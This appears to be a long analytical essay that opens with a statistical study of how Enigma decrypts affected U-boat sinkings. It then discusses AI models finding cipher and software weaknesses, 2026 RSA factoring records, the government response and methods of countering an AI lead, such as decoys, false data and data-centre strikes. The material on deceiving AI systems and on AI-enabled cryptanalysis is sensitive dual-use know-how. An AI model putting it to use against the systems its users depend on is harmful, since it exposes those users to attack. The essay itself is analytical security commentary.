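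Before the event, the difference between the groups' success rates was steady. Afterwards, the U-boats that had revealed their positions sank 0.72 fewer merchant ships per 100 days on patrol. The average for all U-boats was 0.89, so this was a fall of about 80 percent, and it lasted at least five days. Decrypts that gave no position had no such effect. This suggests that the content of the messages mattered, since direction-finding stations could take a bearing on any transmission.

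The U-boats' own chance of surviving the next five days fell by only 1.1 percentage points, or about one extra U-boat sunk for every 90 revealing messages. This figure can't be compared directly with the 80 percent, because it is an absolute change and the 80 percent is a relative one. A U-boat on patrol had a 0.68 percent chance of being sunk on any given day, or roughly 3.4 percent over five days, so an extra 1.1 points increased the danger by about a third. Decrypts did much more to protect ships than to sink U-boats, but their effect on U-boats was not negligible.

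German procedure provides a second test. Operators kept the same rotor order for two days, so Bletchley found the key about eight hours sooner on even dates than on odd ones, compared with an average of 30 hours for all days. In 1944 and 1945, U-boats hit 23 percent fewer merchant ships on even dates, while U-boat losses showed no clear pattern. This evidence is weaker because the gap between odd and even dates was about the same size in ships per day when Bletchley could not read the traffic, although it was then only 6 percent of much higher losses and could easily have been chance.

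To estimate the total effect, Oehlen multiplies the reduction in sinkings by six days and by 7,443 revealed positions:

0.0072 × 6 × 7,443 ≈ 322 ships saved by rerouting

He then simulates the war without the extra U-boat losses. U-boats would have spent about 5,200 more days on patrol and sunk another 99 ships, which brings the total saved to 421. The Allies lost 601 ships in the period, so decrypts prevented about 40 percent of the 1,022 potential losses.

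The first figure may be too high. If a U-boat revealed its position twice in one week, the calculation counts some of the same days twice. As a check, Oehlen compared German submarines with Italian and Japanese ones in the four months before and after December 1942, when Bletchley began reading the Atlantic U-boats' messages again. Sinkings by German submarines fell by about 32 percent relative to the others, which is close to the first figure but lower.

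His decrypts begin in December 1942, after the blackout, so they cannot show directly how much harm the ten-month blackout did. In *Ultra and the Battle of the Atlantic* (Beesly, Rohwer and Knowles, 1977), the German naval historian Jürgen Rohwer gives figures that fill some of this gap. U-boats found 4 percent of North Atlantic convoys in the summer of 1941, when Bletchley was reading their messages without delay, and 18 percent in the rest of that year, when it was reading them a little late. They found 34 percent in the second half of 1942, when Bletchley could not read the messages. An average of 24 U-boats were on the convoy routes in those months, only a few more than in late 1941.

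### Restraint, or U-boats that were hard to sink?

Oehlen attributes part of the gap between ships saved and U-boats sunk to deliberate restraint. A plainer explanation is that moving a convoy was much easier than finding and destroying a submarine.

He describes one case of each. On the morning of 12 October 1941, Bletchley told the Admiralty that four U-boats threatened convoy SC 48. The Admiralty received the warning at 10.40 and advised Washington at 11.10, and by 13.15 the convoy had orders to turn. Nobody had to know exactly where the U-boats were, or go anywhere near them. (Another U-boat met the convoy by chance three days later, and the Germans eventually sank nine of its ships.)

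U-860, on its way to the Indian Ocean, reported its exact position south of St Helena on 9 June 1944. The Allies read the message a day later. An American escort carrier and four destroyers had already left Brazil to look for the U-boat, but their aircraft did not sight it until 15 June. It might still have escaped if its captain had stayed submerged, but he surfaced to give his anti-aircraft gunners more practice, and the aircraft sank it.

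Patrick Beesly, who had been deputy head of the Admiralty's Submarine Tracking Room, considered information more than 48 hours old useful mainly as background. By his account, the delay in reading Shark ranged from nothing to ten days in the first five months of 1943. The Germans also disguised the grid references in their position reports, and the Admiralty could take days to work out each new disguise. U-boats made navigation errors too. These problems mattered less for a convoy, which could avoid a whole area, than for an aircraft looking for one submarine.

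Oehlen's evidence for restraint fits his model's predictions but also has other explanations. Position reports endangered U-boats more in 1944 and 1945 than in 1942 and 1943, and the model predicts such a rise as peace approaches. But Oehlen acknowledges that the Allies also had better radar and more aircraft by then. Bletchley was also reading messages much faster, so Allied forces were searching places that U-boats had left more recently.

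Nearly all the added danger was to the more successful half of the commanders, whose chance of surviving the five days dropped by 1.9 percentage points. The Allies would have targeted these commanders if they could sink only a few U-boats without arousing suspicion, but also if they had too few ships and aircraft to chase every U-boat. The most successful commanders probably took more risks anyway.

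Oehlen finds a clear effect in American waters and almost none in British waters, but this is weaker evidence of a difference between British and American practice than it looks. He divides the North Atlantic at 6.31° West, roughly the longitude of Dublin, because American forces sank no U-boats there any farther east. Nearly the whole open Atlantic therefore counts as American, including convoy routes that British and Canadian warships protected. The result may reflect the difference between the open ocean and European coastal waters more than national attitudes to secrecy.

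His explanation for the large effect on merchant shipping also rests on the doubtful assumption that German commanders could not easily see the Allies rerouting convoys. Until June 1943, the B-Dienst was reading many of the rerouting orders. Kenneth Knowles, who ran the US Navy's U-boat tracking room, recalled in *Ultra and the Battle of the Atlantic* that the Germans became suspicious when convoys changed course just as a new line of U-boats formed. Rerouting was therefore riskier than the model allows. The Allies did it anyway, perhaps because they considered the ships worth the risk.

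The documents support the case for restraint better than the statistics do. The Admiralty forbade operations that might lead the enemy to suspect the source. Group Captain Humphreys, a senior officer at Bletchley, reported in October 1945 that in the Mediterranean the Allies did not attack supply ships unless a second source, such as air reconnaissance, had clearly revealed them. He thought the Allies had been too timid at first but did not regret it, given their inexperience. In 1944 the head of the Royal Navy advised temporarily suspending operations against U-boats after a run of successes.

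Knowles confirmed that the Americans also required a second source, either a sighting or a direction-finding fix. They came closest to breaking the rule when a tanker U-boat was due to refuel several others in a remote part of the South Atlantic. Their only cover was a doubtful aircraft sighting and a partial fix, but they attacked and, as Knowles remembered it, sank the tanker and two other U-boats. His British counterpart, Rodger Winn, signalled "Too true to be good". A commander who survived the attack questioned the security of German communications, but his doubts had no effect.

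Knowles thought the Americans bolder than the British, who "had so much more to lose". The Americans protected the secret by limiting who knew it. At headquarters only three people handled the decrypts, perhaps half a dozen senior officers knew they existed, and commanders at sea did not know. Fewer people could give the secret away, which may have made it safer to act on it more often.

The need for a second source must have prevented some attacks, but a patrol aircraft could often supply one, so the rule might delay an attack without stopping it. The Allies certainly practised restraint, but we don't know how much of the low figure for U-boat losses it explains. The delays and the difficulty of the search could account for most of it. Measuring the effect of restraint would require knowing which attacks the Allies considered and called off, and Oehlen found no systematic account of this.

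The tanker U-boats show how easy it is to overestimate the part decrypts played in attacks. Oehlen cites David Kahn's view that the Allies chose them as the first targets for Enigma intelligence. In the summer of 1943 the Allies sank nine of the 12 tankers at sea, a count that includes some large minelayers. But *WWII Myths* (2012), a blog on wartime intelligence, quotes the historian Clay Blair, who found from a secret American study of 1952 that decrypts had helped to sink only two of the nine. Aircraft sank most of the others, largely because Dönitz had ordered his U-boats to stay on the surface and fight back.

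### What the Germans concluded, and what caution cost

German investigators reviewed Enigma's security several times, partly because of losses they could not explain. Allied messages that Germany had decrypted gave only approximate positions for U-boats, and the investigators concluded that these came from direction finding. The British encouraged such mistakes by publicly crediting air reconnaissance and spreading a rumour about radar that could detect U-boats at great distances.

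The Germans also misread the results of their own countermeasure. According to Oehlen, they saw no immediate change in the fighting after they introduced Shark in February 1942, and took this as a sign that Enigma had been secure all along. But the U-boats had already begun sinking large numbers of ships off the American coast, where decrypts were less useful. A rival that watches results, as in Oehlen's game, can draw the wrong conclusion if something else changes at the same time.

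Some commanders may have been more suspicious than their headquarters. The more successful ones reported their position on about 4 percent of days early in their careers and about 3 percent after 300 days on patrol, while the rate for less successful ones did not change. This evidence is only suggestive, but fewer position reports would have given the Allies less information even if the cipher stayed the same.

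Oehlen also estimates that the Allies would have saved about 80 more ships if they had sunk U-boats as efficiently from the start as they did in 1944 and 1945. Even if restraint in attacking explains the whole difference, that loss is small compared with what decrypts saved, which by his figures was an average of about 14 or 15 ships a month over 29 months. Bolder attacks that provoked a six-month blackout, a little over half as long as the one in 1942, would have lost the Allies more ships than they saved. In early 1943, when the U-boats were most dangerous, a shorter blackout would have been enough.

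## What becomes of the flaws and cipher weaknesses that AI finds?

Britain hid its success against Enigma so that Germany would have no reason to change the cipher. AI companies whose models find weaknesses in software and ciphers mostly want them fixed, because the companies and their customers depend on the same software and ciphers as everyone else. But until users update the software or replace the cipher, an attacker who knows of the weakness has much the same advantage as Bletchley Park had from a broken cipher.

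A vulnerability is a flaw in software or in a cipher that an attacker can use until someone fixes it. Developers usually fix software with a patch, a corrected version of the program that everyone who runs it has to install. Suppose 1,000 companies run a faulty program, and each week half of those still exposed install the patch. After three weeks 125 are still exposed, and after ten weeks only one. An attacker targeting one particular company may lose the chance on the first day, while one who will settle for any victim has more than two months. The patch can even help the second attacker, since anyone can compare the old code with the new and see what changed.

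A cipher with a mathematical weakness is harder to repair. Users have to adopt a longer key or switch to another cipher, and both ends of every connection must support the change.

Keeping a flaw secret is also riskier when many people are searching with similar models. Someone else may find and report it, which lowers its Persistence and gives an attacker more reason to use it early.

In August 2026 more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). They worried about hospitals, water treatment plants and other critical infrastructure, because AI was making sophisticated attacks cheaper and letting more people carry them out.

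### What the RSA records mean for key lengths

RSA is a widely used public-key cipher. Each user publishes one key, which anyone can use to encipher a message, and keeps secret another key that deciphers it. The public key contains a large number made by multiplying two secret primes. Anyone with a calculator can factor 3,233 into 53 × 61, but nobody has publicly shown how to factor a well-chosen number of 617 digits (2,048 bits). Nobody has proved that factoring such numbers must be difficult, either. *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that public-key encryption depends on shaky mathematical assumptions, which AI might overturn.

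Cryptographers use a set of challenge numbers to measure how much protection a number of a given length provides. From 2020 until September 2026, the largest one publicly known to have been factored had 829 bits. On 3 September, Eric Lu announced that he had factored an 862-bit number (Cook, 2026, *New RSA number factored*). On 19 September, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with the company's model Claude and published the two primes in *RSA-896* (2026). Both men used AI agents to adapt existing software to graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that also run AI models.

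Weis's calculation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, according to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, so about 1,100 GPUs must have been running at once. The website *Is RSA broken?* (2026) estimates that a 2048-bit number is 35 billion times as hard. At the same efficiency it would take

30 GPU-years × 35 billion ≈ 1 trillion GPU-years

Factoring a 1024-bit number would take only about 30 times as much work as the 896-bit one, by the usual rule for how the work grows with length. That is roughly 900 GPU-years, or about a month on 10,000 GPUs. Ivezic (2026) reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that Weis concluded 1024-bit keys are now vulnerable to many organisations with large numbers of GPUs.

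Most users had already switched to longer keys. McPherrin (2026) notes in *I've factored the RSA keys of a Certificate Authority…* that websites stopped using 1024-bit keys in the certificates that identify them more than a decade ago, and now use keys of at least 2,048 bits. For fun, he factored a 512-bit key from a defunct Canadian company whose certificates the Netscape browser had trusted in 1999. Researchers factored a 512-bit challenge number later that year, but Netscape did not remove the company's key until 2002.

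The 2026 records came from faster engineering, which longer keys counter well. A mathematical discovery could do much more damage. If it cut the work a millionfold, breaking a 2048-bit key would take about a million GPU-years, or one year on a million GPUs. Users could lengthen their keys again, unless breaking longer keys took so little extra work that no practical length was safe. A large enough quantum computer would give attackers such a method against RSA, which is why governments were planning to replace the cipher well before AI began to contribute.

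### The discoveries of late 2026

By the summer of 2026, AI models were also finding weaknesses in the mathematics of ciphers. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two results from its model Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. The other improved an attack on a version of AES, the most widely used cipher that uses a shared secret key, that scrambles the data seven times instead of ten. Neither result threatened a system in use. The HAWK research took the model about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*.

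Some of these results are much easier to check than others, as the cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026). The attack on HAWK takes a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the keys. Confirming a subtle improvement like the one for AES is harder and may require human experts. People could therefore take longer to confirm a weakness than a model takes to find it.

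On 30 November Anthropic published findings about ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two ciphers that the US government has chosen to replace RSA and its relatives. They are called post-quantum ciphers because they should withstand quantum computers, and they rest on problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Anthropic said the findings posed no practical threat but left it "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics over the long run, as Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. An attacker would need a quantum computer far more powerful than any that exists, and the findings do not improve the known attacks by ordinary computers. NIST (2026), which sets the standards, assessed the work and remained confident in both ciphers.

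The details of another discovery are still secret. On 5 December, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. According to the statement, the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, but they do not affect the post-quantum standards or pose an immediate threat to the public. The companies have restricted access to the findings and will not publish their methods.

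Neither the companies nor the government has named the ciphers. They also have not revealed whether the discovery breaks a cipher completely or only weakens the assumptions behind it, according to Johnson (2026) in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had received a briefing, advised people to assume that the discovery concerns anything using RSA or elliptic curves, another common kind of public-key cipher (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). His advice on how to prepare does not confirm that either cipher is weak.

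### Should the research stop?

The companies had been talking to the US government since the summer. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA) that their models were improving unexpectedly fast at the relevant mathematics. The companies had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. The government asked them to pause. According to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026), the agency wanted to limit further work to a small team that would coordinate with it.

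It was unclear at first whether all three companies had agreed to pause their AI research into cryptography. The joint statement announced no pause, and VandeHei could not say on 6 December whether every company had complied. The next day, *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cited a Reuters report that all three had. The NSA was still considering limits on such research, according to *NSA Weighs Limits on AI Cryptography Research* (Abdullahi, 2026).

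One reason for a pause is the risk of theft. Some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work and use it to break encryption. Pausing would avoid making discoveries that could leak, though even half-finished work might save a thief a great deal of effort.

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for her work on the foundations of cryptography, argues against slowing the research. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, accepts that researchers should take care over how and when they disclose a weakness, and she welcomes cooperation with security agencies. But she considers that a different matter from discovering less. People trust a cipher because many experts have tried and failed to break it. Nor does she think that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a handful of companies,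 so a pause would not prevent adversaries from making them. (Goldwasser co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products. The AI companies, which cite her article, also have an interest in continuing their research.)

Her argument is about rediscovery and does not address the risk of theft. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which supports her view that others will too, but both had unreleased models that were probably stronger than those available to most rivals. A short pause while users replace their ciphers might therefore reduce the danger of theft and do little harm. A long pause would be harder to defend, because rivals would keep searching while defenders stopped learning which of their own ciphers were weak.

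### Years to change a cipher

On 2 December the NSA urged everyone who runs or supplies American national security systems to speed up the move to post-quantum ciphers. It and two other government offices also said that the recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". According to Otto, an executive order earlier in 2026 had already moved the main federal deadline from 2035 to 2030. EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026) gives separate federal dates for digital signatures and for key establishment, the step in which two computers agree on a secret key.

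| Who has to change | Date |
|---|---|
| Suppliers of new US national security systems | From 1 January 2027 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, for their own systems | First half of 2027 |
| Google, for its own systems | 2029 |
| US federal agencies, for key establishment | 2030 |
| US federal agencies, for digital signatures | 2031 |
| Everyone who follows NIST's standards | Old public-key ciphers disallowed after 2035 |

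The Admiralty took about ten months to replace Naval Cypher No. 3 after Bletchley learned that Germany was reading it, even though the cipher had a known list of users. Today many organisations don't know where all their ciphers are. The NSA advises them to begin with an inventory and to identify equipment that nobody can update. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), NIST's official guide, covers changes to network protocols, software libraries, hardware and the systems that issue certificates, and to the applications that rely on them. Chris Hickman of the security company Keyfactor, quoted by Otto, expects the change to be hardest for critical infrastructure and other organisations that lack the money or staff to move quickly.

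Computers that have switched to a new cipher must still communicate with those that have not. The German navy had the same problem with the M4, and its solution, leaving the fourth rotor in neutral, helped Hut 8 break the cipher again. A server that still accepts an old cipher for older customers leaves those connections exposed. One safeguard is a hybrid, which combines an old cipher with a new one so that an attacker has to break both. Hybrids are attractive now because researchers have found weaknesses in some current ciphers and reasons to doubt the mathematics of two replacements.

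### Harvest now, decrypt later

A new cipher does not protect messages already sent, as with the Soviet telegrams that the Venona project attacked. An eavesdropper can record enciphered data today and read it if someone breaks the cipher in 10 or 20 years. Security experts call this "harvest now, decrypt later", and the NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting data for this purpose.

Eisele gives the example of a program that encrypts files. After he switches it from RSA to ML-KEM, a file encrypted the week before still opens with its original RSA key. If someone has already copied that file, deleting or re-encrypting the original doesn't change the copy.

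The danger depends on how long the contents have to stay secret. A U-boat's position lost most of its value within days. But suppose a foreign ministry sends a report in 2029 that must stay secret for 25 years, then moves to a new cipher in 2030. The old cipher still has to hold until 2054. If it is broken in 2040, anyone who recorded the report can read it 14 years too soon, along with everything else they collected that was encrypted with that cipher.

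Signatures are less exposed to this kind of delay. Someone who learns in 2040 how to forge signatures under an old scheme gains little if every computer stopped accepting that scheme in 2031. This is probably why the federal deadline for key establishment comes before the one for signatures.

### The finding and the finder

Repairing a flaw does not affect the model that found it. Anyone with access to that model can immediately use it on another program. The codebreaker in the toy weather station was in the same position on Tuesday, when he had lost Monday's letters but still had the method.

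Someone using AI to find flaws has one advantage over Hut 8. Hut 8 could do little with new messages unless it had cribs from old ones, whereas a model needs only a program or a cipher to examine. Anyone can read the code of much of the world's software and the designs of standard ciphers. A patch removes a flaw from that material but leaves the rest available to examine.

The skill is also not limited to one kind of target. The same model found better attacks on both HAWK and AES, which have little mathematics in common. Replacing a vulnerable cipher may therefore stop a particular attack, but the model that found the attack can still be used against the replacement.

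AI models also get better at finding weaknesses while users are still repairing the earlier ones. In July, Anthropic published weaknesses in a candidate scheme and a shortened cipher. By December, Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed weaknesses in cryptography that the internet already relied on. Outsiders cannot tell exactly how fast the models improved in between, because the companies have not released the newer models and are keeping the dates of their discoveries secret.

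Attacks on computer systems show a similar trend. In February, OpenAI's paper *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) listed as an open question how far AI would lower the resources needed for cyberattacks.

Seven months later, OpenAI said that its model Astra had reached a "critical" level of cyber ability and that it would at first limit the strongest of those abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). This lets defenders use the model before attackers can, as long as the company keeps control of access. Patches fix individual flaws, but they don't remove the model's ability to find more for anyone who has it.

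### Could the flaws run out?

Defenders can also use these models to search their own source code for flaws, including code they never publish, and they can do so before releasing a program. The companies that warned of attacks in August also argued in their letter that AI was already helping defenders repair weaknesses that had built up for years, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026).

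If a program has a limited number of flaws, every repair leaves fewer for attackers. Suppose it starts with 1,000 flaws, and defenders find and fix a fifth of those left in each round of searching. After ten rounds, only about 107 would remain (1,000 × 0.8¹⁰), so even a finder as skilled as before would have fewer left to find.

Programs keep changing, however. If developers add 50 new flaws before each round, the number left afterwards settles at *x*, where

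*x* = 0.8(*x* + 50), so *x* = 200

A better model that finds half the flaws each time would bring this number down to 50. But if maintainers fix only a quarter of what the original model finds, the number settles at 950, hardly better than at the start. Finding flaws faster therefore helps defenders only if they can also fix them faster.

A stronger model may also find flaws that an earlier one could not, so defenders who have fixed every flaw one model found still don't know how many more the next one will find.

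The prospects are better for ciphers, because there are few of them, they rarely change, and experts can test them before anyone depends on them. Claude's work on HAWK exposed a weakness while the scheme was still a candidate. Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thinks this is about the best time for AI to become good at breaking ciphers, because the world is already replacing its old ones. The mathematical problems that withstand AI's attacks would deserve more confidence than they do now.

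Green allows for a worse outcome, in which AI undermines all the hard problems that public-key ciphers depend on. He mentions Minicrypt, a hypothetical world described by the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo, where people who already share a secret key can still communicate safely but public-key encryption is impossible. Strangers on the internet would need some other way to exchange keys, such as a courier, and would face the same supply problem that limited the one-time pad.

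Mathematical proof could rule out some attacks. Developers can prove that a program meets its specification, and cryptographers can prove that breaking a cipher is at least as hard as solving a particular problem. AI may make such proofs practical for ordinary software. But a proof about a public-key cipher usually still assumes that the underlying problem is hard, and a proof about a program covers only what the specification includes. In *some notes about anthropics new results*, Green warns that even a computer-checked proof depends heavily on the theorem's wording, and that judging the wording often takes a human expert.

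## Can a rival cancel a lead in AI without matching it?

The German navy did not have to be good at codebreaking to lock Hut 8 out of the U-boats' messages. A follower in AI would gain a great deal if it could similarly make the leader's models useless without having comparable models itself. Patching the software flaws that the leader's model has found does not achieve this, because the model can look for others. Whether another countermeasure could work depends on how closely a lead in AI resembles the advantage that Hut 8 lost.

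### Why a new cipher was enough

Hut 8's knowledge of the Atlantic U-boats depended on a single system, their cipher. The German navy controlled it and could easily change it by issuing new keys, codebooks and a rotor. After such a change, Hut 8's mathematicians had little other use for their skill against those U-boats and could not, for example, help find them by radar.

A government with a general lead in AI can use the same models to examine satellite photographs, plan supply routes, search for software flaws and help design weapons, so its lead does not depend on any one system. Pruet and colleagues observe that large improvements in mathematics, coding and writing have tended to arrive together, so the first developer to reach one threshold may be the first to reach many. A rival that hides its troops from satellites does not reduce the leader's advantage in designing weapons.

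The follower also doesn't control most of what the leader works on. It can change its own codes, networks and vehicles, but much of research and manufacturing doesn't involve attacking an opponent's system. If the leader uses AI to develop a better battery, for example, the follower can't change the chemistry to spoil the result.

Even where the follower controls the target, changing it may be very expensive. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast, so the next decade brings a century's worth of progress. A navy whose submarines became easy to find would need different submarines or another way to protect its nuclear weapons, not just a new codebook. Either solution would take decades at the usual pace.

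AI can also uncover the same secret in several ways. Even if a government encrypts its orders perfectly, a model might infer them from truck movements and fuel purchases. A new cipher would also not protect secrets that others can discover independently. British intelligence discovered public-key cryptography and kept it secret, but outsiders worked it out a few years later, and a capable enough model could do the same with the principles of a weapon. Pruet and colleagues treat how far AI will shorten the life of secrets as an open question.

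Superior planning would be even harder to counter. If the leader's system can reliably look 12 decisions ahead and the follower's only eight, the leader can set a trap that closes on the tenth decision, beyond what the follower can reliably foresee. The follower can avoid complicated situations, but it can't cancel the leader's advantage the way a codebreaker's target can by changing its cipher key.

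All this concerns a general lead in AI, but a particular use of AI may be as fragile as access to a cipher. A model that recognises one type of missile launcher from the air depends on the launcher's appearance, which the crew can change with paint and netting.

### Hiding and false targets

Before the war of 2026, Israel spent years studying daily life in Tehran through hacked traffic cameras, mobile phone networks and human sources. *The Four Hour Cyber War on Iran* (Uren, 2026) reports that Israel was monitoring nearly all the city's traffic cameras, one of which showed where senior officials' bodyguards and drivers liked to park. The surveillance helped Israel time the strike that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Once bombs were falling, officials went to bunkers, and their old habits no longer showed where they would be.

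Changing their routine took few resources and no skill in surveillance, but it came too late to save Khamenei. Like Israel's analysts, a model trained on people's habits depends on those habits staying the same, but its owner can still choose to use it before they change.

China's army is preparing to deceive AI more actively. *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) describes its training in "counter-AI warfare". Troops learn to change how their vehicles look to cameras, radar and heat sensors, to put false data into an opponent's systems and to swamp its computers with noise.

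How well decoys work depends partly on how good the opponent's model is. Suppose an army has 100 real launchers and 900 decoys. A model recognises 95 percent of the launchers but also mistakes 10 percent of the decoys for real ones, so its list of targets contains 95 launchers and 90 decoys. Nearly half the missiles fired at those targets would hit decoys. A better model that mistakes only 1 percent of the decoys would list 95 launchers and nine decoys. The army would then need 9,000 decoys to put 90 on the list.

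The better model makes deception ten times as expensive in this example, but fitting the decoys with heaters that imitate engines may be a cheaper way for the army to raise the model's error rate again. The leader must then retrain the model on correctly labeled pictures of launchers and new decoys. A 2019 article in War on the Rocks makes a similar point about detecting forged data. Detectors learn from genuine examples, and an adversary can spoil these by adding false signs of forgery to its real radio signals. The article predicts "fog of war machines", automated planners that would produce deception faster than analysts could sort it out.

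False data can also harm the side that produces it. Its own commanders rely on sensors and models, so they have to know which signals are false and keep the enemy from finding out. Chinese officers are training their teams to notice when their own machines are wrong. Planting false data in an opponent's systems requires access to them. Grossman and Goldman (2026), in *From Data to Victory*, note that an adversary can prepare this access in peacetime for use in a war. But the leader may find and close it before the follower uses it, and the follower would then lose a secret advantage of its own.

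### Numbers, noise and disconnection

A weaker side can also send more machines than the leader's better ones can handle. ScienceBlog describes a scenario from a study by RAND, an American research organisation, in which 950 cheap drones defeat a smaller number of superior ones. The calculation uses a model of combat from the First World War. In the best-known model of that period, Lanchester's square law,

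fighting strength = quality of each unit × (number of units)²

By this rule, a side with 300 drones would need each of them to be about ten times as effective as the enemy's to match a swarm of 950 (950² ÷ 300² ≈ 10). But the law assumes that every drone can attack any enemy drone at once, which favours large numbers. The follower also has to build the swarm, and the leader can build one too. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, the RAND study (Burdette, 2026), advises the American military to use AI for mass, deception, resilience against cyberattacks and "mission command", which leaves more decisions to junior commanders. These methods may cancel an advantage in the quality of individual weapons, but a leader in AI can also use them.

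Some Chinese theorists would instead put pressure on an opponent's decisions. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026) describes "dissipative warfare", which Wang Ronghui set out in the Chinese army's newspaper in 2023 and 2025. The aim is to create confusion faster than the enemy can resolve it. In Ruzic's reading, Western forces are vulnerable during the time humans take to review what their machines recommend. The leader in AI could remove this delay by giving the machines more authority, but then it would catch fewer of their mistakes.

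The surest protection against a skilled hacker is to disconnect. Iran shut down the internet across the country about four hours into the war. Uren doubts that this was purely a response to hacking, since the government usually does the same during protests, but he suggests that such shutdowns may limit what cyber operations can achieve in wartime. The more damage the operations do, the more reason the victim has to take drastic measures.

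A national shutdown also cuts off banks, hospitals and businesses. Iran had already lost its supreme leader by then. A country can instead keep only its vital systems permanently offline, which is less disruptive but also less reliable. Stuxnet reached the control systems at Natanz even though they had no direct internet connection. An offline power station also loses remote maintenance and any benefit it might have had from online AI.

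AI may increase the need for such precautions. Sulmeyer (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that cyber operations have mostly fallen short of strategic expectations, mainly because human experts were scarce, and that AI can relieve this shortage. A follower might therefore have to disconnect more of its economy, and for longer, to get the same protection.

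### Drones in Ukraine

Within a few years, the war in Ukraine has tested both radio jamming as a countermeasure to drones and the responses to it. Pilots flew small attack drones by radio, watching video from the drones' cameras. A jammer near the target could drown out the signal, and without video or control the pilot's skill was useless. Like a new cipher, jamming cheaply attacked the one link that everything else depended on.

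In 2024 Ukraine began to get round jamming with onboard image tracking, or "pixel lock". The pilot flies the drone by radio until the target is in view, then hands over to the software before the drone comes within range of the jammer. A model stores the patch of the picture that contains the target. It then scores patches of later frames by how likely they are to show the same object, and the drone uses the scores to follow the target and steer towards it. The drone no longer needs the radio link, so jamming cannot stop the final approach. Grossman and Goldman point out that expensive weapons had used this kind of tracking since the 1970s. Now it was cheap enough for mass-produced drones, and the American company Auterion formed a partnership with a Ukrainian manufacturer to supply them.

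In 2025 Russia regained an advantage with drones that trail a fibre-optic cable. Video and commands travel through the cable, so jammers cannot block them. This requires no AI, but the drone has to carry the reel and cannot fly farther than the cable's length.

Russia's cable did not cancel Ukraine's tracking software. Both were ways to get around jamming, and each side could keep using its own. Anyone who relied on jammers for protection suffered the lasting loss, although jammers still work against drones that depend on radio all the way to the target. Image tracking can fail if smoke or a row of trees hides the target from the camera.

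Ukraine did not keep its advantage in onboard targeting either. Russia's Lancet, an attack drone that costs $30,000 to $35,000, used smuggled Nvidia modules for autonomous targeting. Russia claimed that by mid-2024 the Lancet was hitting 77.7 percent of its targets. Ukraine was using another autonomous drone, the Bumblebee, by early 2025, and Russian specialists were soon examining captured ones. Ruzic reports that the Lancet's makers respond to problems found in combat within weeks, while Western defence programmes typically take five to ten years to turn an idea into a weapon in service.

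So neither side kept an exclusive gain for much more than a year. Both kept the ability to attack without a radio link, but neither got it from a lead in frontier AI, since the models on board were small and the cable needed no model. Grossman and Goldman conclude that a good enough model in a working weapon is worth more than a better one in the laboratory. If they are right, a follower may have a smaller battlefield advantage to cancel than the gap between the best models suggests.

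### Attacks on data centres

The follower could attack the computers that the leader's AI runs on, without changing its own systems. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a third in Bahrain was damaged. According to Georgia Tech, no country had deliberately targeted commercial data centres in wartime before. Amazon reported structural damage and disrupted power, and its fire-suppression systems also caused water damage (Fortune, 2026).

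In September Amazon concluded that it could not restore data held only at two of the sites. But most customers had already resumed work elsewhere from backups or copies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. A developer can likewise protect a trained model by keeping copies of the weights in several places. An attack would still deprive the developer of the compute to run the model or train the next one.

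In October Ukrainian drones disabled three data centres belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company. The strikes were part of a series that seemed to be aimed at Russia's ambitions in AI, according to KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*. The sites housed Yandex's supercomputers, which run on American-designed Nvidia chips that Russia cannot easily replace.

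Neither attack cancelled a lead at the frontier. Iran hit regional sites of a company that has many other sites, and Russia was already as much as three to five years behind the United States and China. But the victims differed in how well they could recover, and that matters for any follower considering this strategy. A leader usually has more data centres and better access to chips, so if both sides attack each other's data centres, the follower may end up further behind.

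The leader would be more exposed if it concentrated its training in a few enormous sites. Data centres are large, cannot move and are hard to conceal. Iran has threatened the Stargate campus in the United Arab Emirates, which was originally planned to cover ten square miles. The Council on Foreign Relations says the project is reportedly under review.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

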